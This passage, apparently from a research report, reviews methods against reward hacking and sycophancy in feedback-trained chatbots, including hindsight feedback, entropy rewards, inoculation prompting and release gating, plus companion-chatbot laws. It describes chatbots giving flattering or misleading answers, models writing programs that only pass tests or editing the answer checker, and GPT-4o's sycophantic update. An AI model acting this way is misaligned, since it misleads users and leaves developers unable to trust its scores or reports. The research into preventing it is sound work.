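Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tested constrained training for dialogue in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained a small language model on everyday conversations with two rewards, one for wording close to a reference reply and one for matching its intent. For each reward, they found the threshold above which higher scores no longer went with better replies, then used adjustable multipliers to keep the scores near those thresholds. This gave better results than training on a fixed sum of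 the rewards. However, they judged the replies by automatic measures, and they needed this measure of quality to find the thresholds. The thresholds also depended on how the two rewards were correlated, so a developer cannot find each one separately and then combine them.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

A rating given right after a reply depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the reply shapes that expectation. Suppose a customer asks whether a camera is waterproof. The chatbot does not know, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the camera is waterproof. The customer gives the reply 9 out of 10 if the chatbot says yes, and 6 if it admits that it cannot confirm this. Training on these ratings would teach the chatbot to say yes.

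*RLHS* (2025), by Liang, Hu and colleagues, delays the judgement. A language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the rater sees the outcome before giving feedback. If the customer would still give a 9 when the camera survived but a 1 when it did not, the confident answer now averages

$$0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6,$$

and the honest answer wins.

The researchers tested this on chatbots that advised people about products, restaurants and online courses. Immediate feedback tended to teach the chatbots to please customers with misleading answers, while feedback given after simulated outcomes made them more useful. Language models played the customers and raters during training. In a later study with people, the chatbots trained with hindsight also did better, but the study tested finished chatbots rather than training them on live users' ratings.

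The chatbot can predict the outcomes itself, because the method works mainly by stopping the rater from relying on the impression the reply created. The predictions still have to be roughly right. In the camera example, the false assurance again gets the higher rating if the simulator puts the chance that the camera is waterproof above 62.5 per cent.

It is much harder to simulate how a year of conversations with a companion chatbot affects someone's friendships. Hindsight also offers little protection when a chatbot changes its user's beliefs or wishes, as in the earlier example of Bob.

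### Keeping the chatbot's range

To counter narrowing, a developer can add a reward for entropy, so that the policy spreads its probability more evenly. If $\alpha$ is the strength of this reward and $\beta$ that of the KL penalty, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\, e^{R(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The entropy reward weakens the effect of $R$, but it also weakens the influence of the starting policy. The earlier example of the user whose dog died shows why the second effect can be a problem.

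| Training | Engages with the loss | Consoles, then changes the subject | Deflects cheerfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| KL penalty of 0.2 | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| KL penalty of 0.2, entropy reward of 0.2 | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| KL penalty of 0.4 | 30% | 41% | 29% |

The entropy reward spreads probability more evenly across replies, good and bad alike. Doubling the KL penalty preserves more of the engaged replies, because the starting policy favoured them. An entropy reward makes more sense when the starting policy is already too narrow.

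A developer can also make sure that the training conversations include enough unpleasant subjects, but the reward for replies to those messages has to change too. If a sentiment score still decides which replies to reinforce, more messages about bereavement will not help and may teach the chatbot to avoid the subject more reliably. The simplest option is to leave sentiment out of the reward for these messages, so that training does not push the chatbot away from its original 60 per cent share of engaged replies. Another is to keep sentiment in the reward and add a bonus for engaging with what the user raised. With a KL penalty of 0.2, a bonus of 0.6 in the example would raise the share of engaged replies to 69 per cent.

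Either option requires a way to recognise the subject, such as a classifier or a hand-labelled set of messages. This will miss some messages, for example when a grieving user may write only that the house is very quiet now. A chatbot can also hack the bonus by repeatedly bringing up a death the user no longer wants to discuss.

Jaques, Pang and their colleagues did not test this remedy in their studies of sentiment rewards. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into training, but these helped little, so the added conversations probably need to resemble the ones in which the reward goes wrong.

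### Inoculation prompting

Another approach is to accept that the training data will contain bad behaviour and try to stop the model from adopting it as a habit. In inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model to behave badly during training, then remove the instruction before release. A chatbot trained on hearts might see the instruction "Gush at the user to win a heart" before every conversation. The aim is for the chatbot to learn to gush when asked, and so to gush less once the instruction is gone.

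*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method by training language models on programming solutions that all cheated on the tests, some of them preceded by an instruction to cheat. Models trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems correctly than those trained without it. The content of the instruction matters, since unrelated instructions worked much worse.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to combine given numbers into a target value, but they could cheat by changing the program that checked the answer. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated almost every time with the inoculating instruction in place and almost never once the researchers removed it.

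Anyone who types a similar instruction can bring the behaviour back, however. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, try to prevent this by using a new token that users cannot type. They first teach an otherwise unchanged model what the token means, then use it as the inoculating instruction, and delete it before release. They compared this with ordinary English instructions, mixing some clean examples into the training data in both cases. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B when nobody asks for the bad behaviour:

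| Behaviour | No inoculation | English instruction | Removable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a stated measure of success (score out of 100) | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| Writing programs that only pass the given tests | 96.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |

Inoculating with the removable token worked as well as inoculating in English on the first two tasks, and the effect was much harder to undo. When a prompt asked for programs that only passed the tests, the model inoculated in English wrote them 76 per cent of the time, while the model trained with the token wrote them 30 per cent of the time, about the same as before this training.

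The results are much weaker for sycophancy, which is closer to what goes wrong in chatbots. The English instruction reduced agreement with wrong answers in Qwen but made almost no difference in OLMo, where the token slightly increased agreement. A third model, Gemma, did not become sycophantic in the first place. The behavior tested, agreeing with incorrect arithmetic, is also far simpler than sycophancy about personal decisions, such as telling a user that he was right to walk out on his family.

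Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 finding that the method only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Most of the tests above used a fixed set of bad examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps finding new ways to exploit the reward, and developers cannot write instructions for those they have not noticed.

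Two variations change what the model is told about its training. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then let it exploit faulty programming tests. They hoped the documents would stop the model from becoming misaligned in other ways as a result, but they did not. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels training examples by how they were evaluated, so that developers can later ask for the behaviour that goes with stricter evaluation. A chatbot could learn, for example, which replies were judged by users' heart reactions and which by an expert. The evidence so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

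### Keeping users' reactions out of the reward

Developers can also give users' reactions less influence on training. At Meta, reducing the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 stopped the repeated farewells but not the rise in safety violations. The company's character team uses predicted reactions to choose training examples, but not in reinforcement learning.

A more restrictive option is to use the score only to block bad releases, which optimizes for the score less strongly than releasing the highest-scoring version. Suppose a company has five candidate versions whose scores are half quality and half luck, as in the earlier example. The highest-scoring version's luck averages 0.82. If the company instead rejects only versions that score more than one standard deviation below average and chooses among the rest by other criteria, the luck averages 0.20. The company also gains only a quarter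 as much quality from the score, so it needs other good criteria for choosing among the remaining versions.

Leaving user reactions out of training is not enough to prevent reward hacking if a company then picks the version that users like best, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Choosing among finished models can favour flattery just as training can, although a choice among five models leaves less room for it than training does.

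Four months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. The company said it had also changed how it used feedback after the GPT-4o update and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone "liked the answer in the moment". This approach would address several of the problems with engagement and approval rewards, but OpenAI does not explain what it changed about feedback or how it measures whether users got what they came for.

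OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. The sycophantic update would have done well on that measure. In the statement, OpenAI also announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. These could help users regardless of the reward used to train the chatbot, but they do not change what made the conversation hard to leave.

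California's and China's laws on companion chatbots mainly regulate the service, not the reward used to train the chatbot. The enacted text of California's SB 243, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), contains no limit on training for engagement. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use. California's SB 1119, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), comes closer to such a limit for children. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or flattering a child excessively. By default, children may chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators that do not determine users' ages must extend these protections to everyone. These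 provisions cover several likely results of engagement training but leave the choice of reward to the operator. Separate limits on using personal information from children's conversations could restrict training on their logs. China's interim measures took effect in July 2026. In the Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 2 applies them to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction, regardless of how the provider trained them. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) classifies Article 10 as a design requirement. A design requirement could affect the choice of reward more directly than a list of forbidden replies, but the classification alone does not show that Article 10 bans training for engagement.
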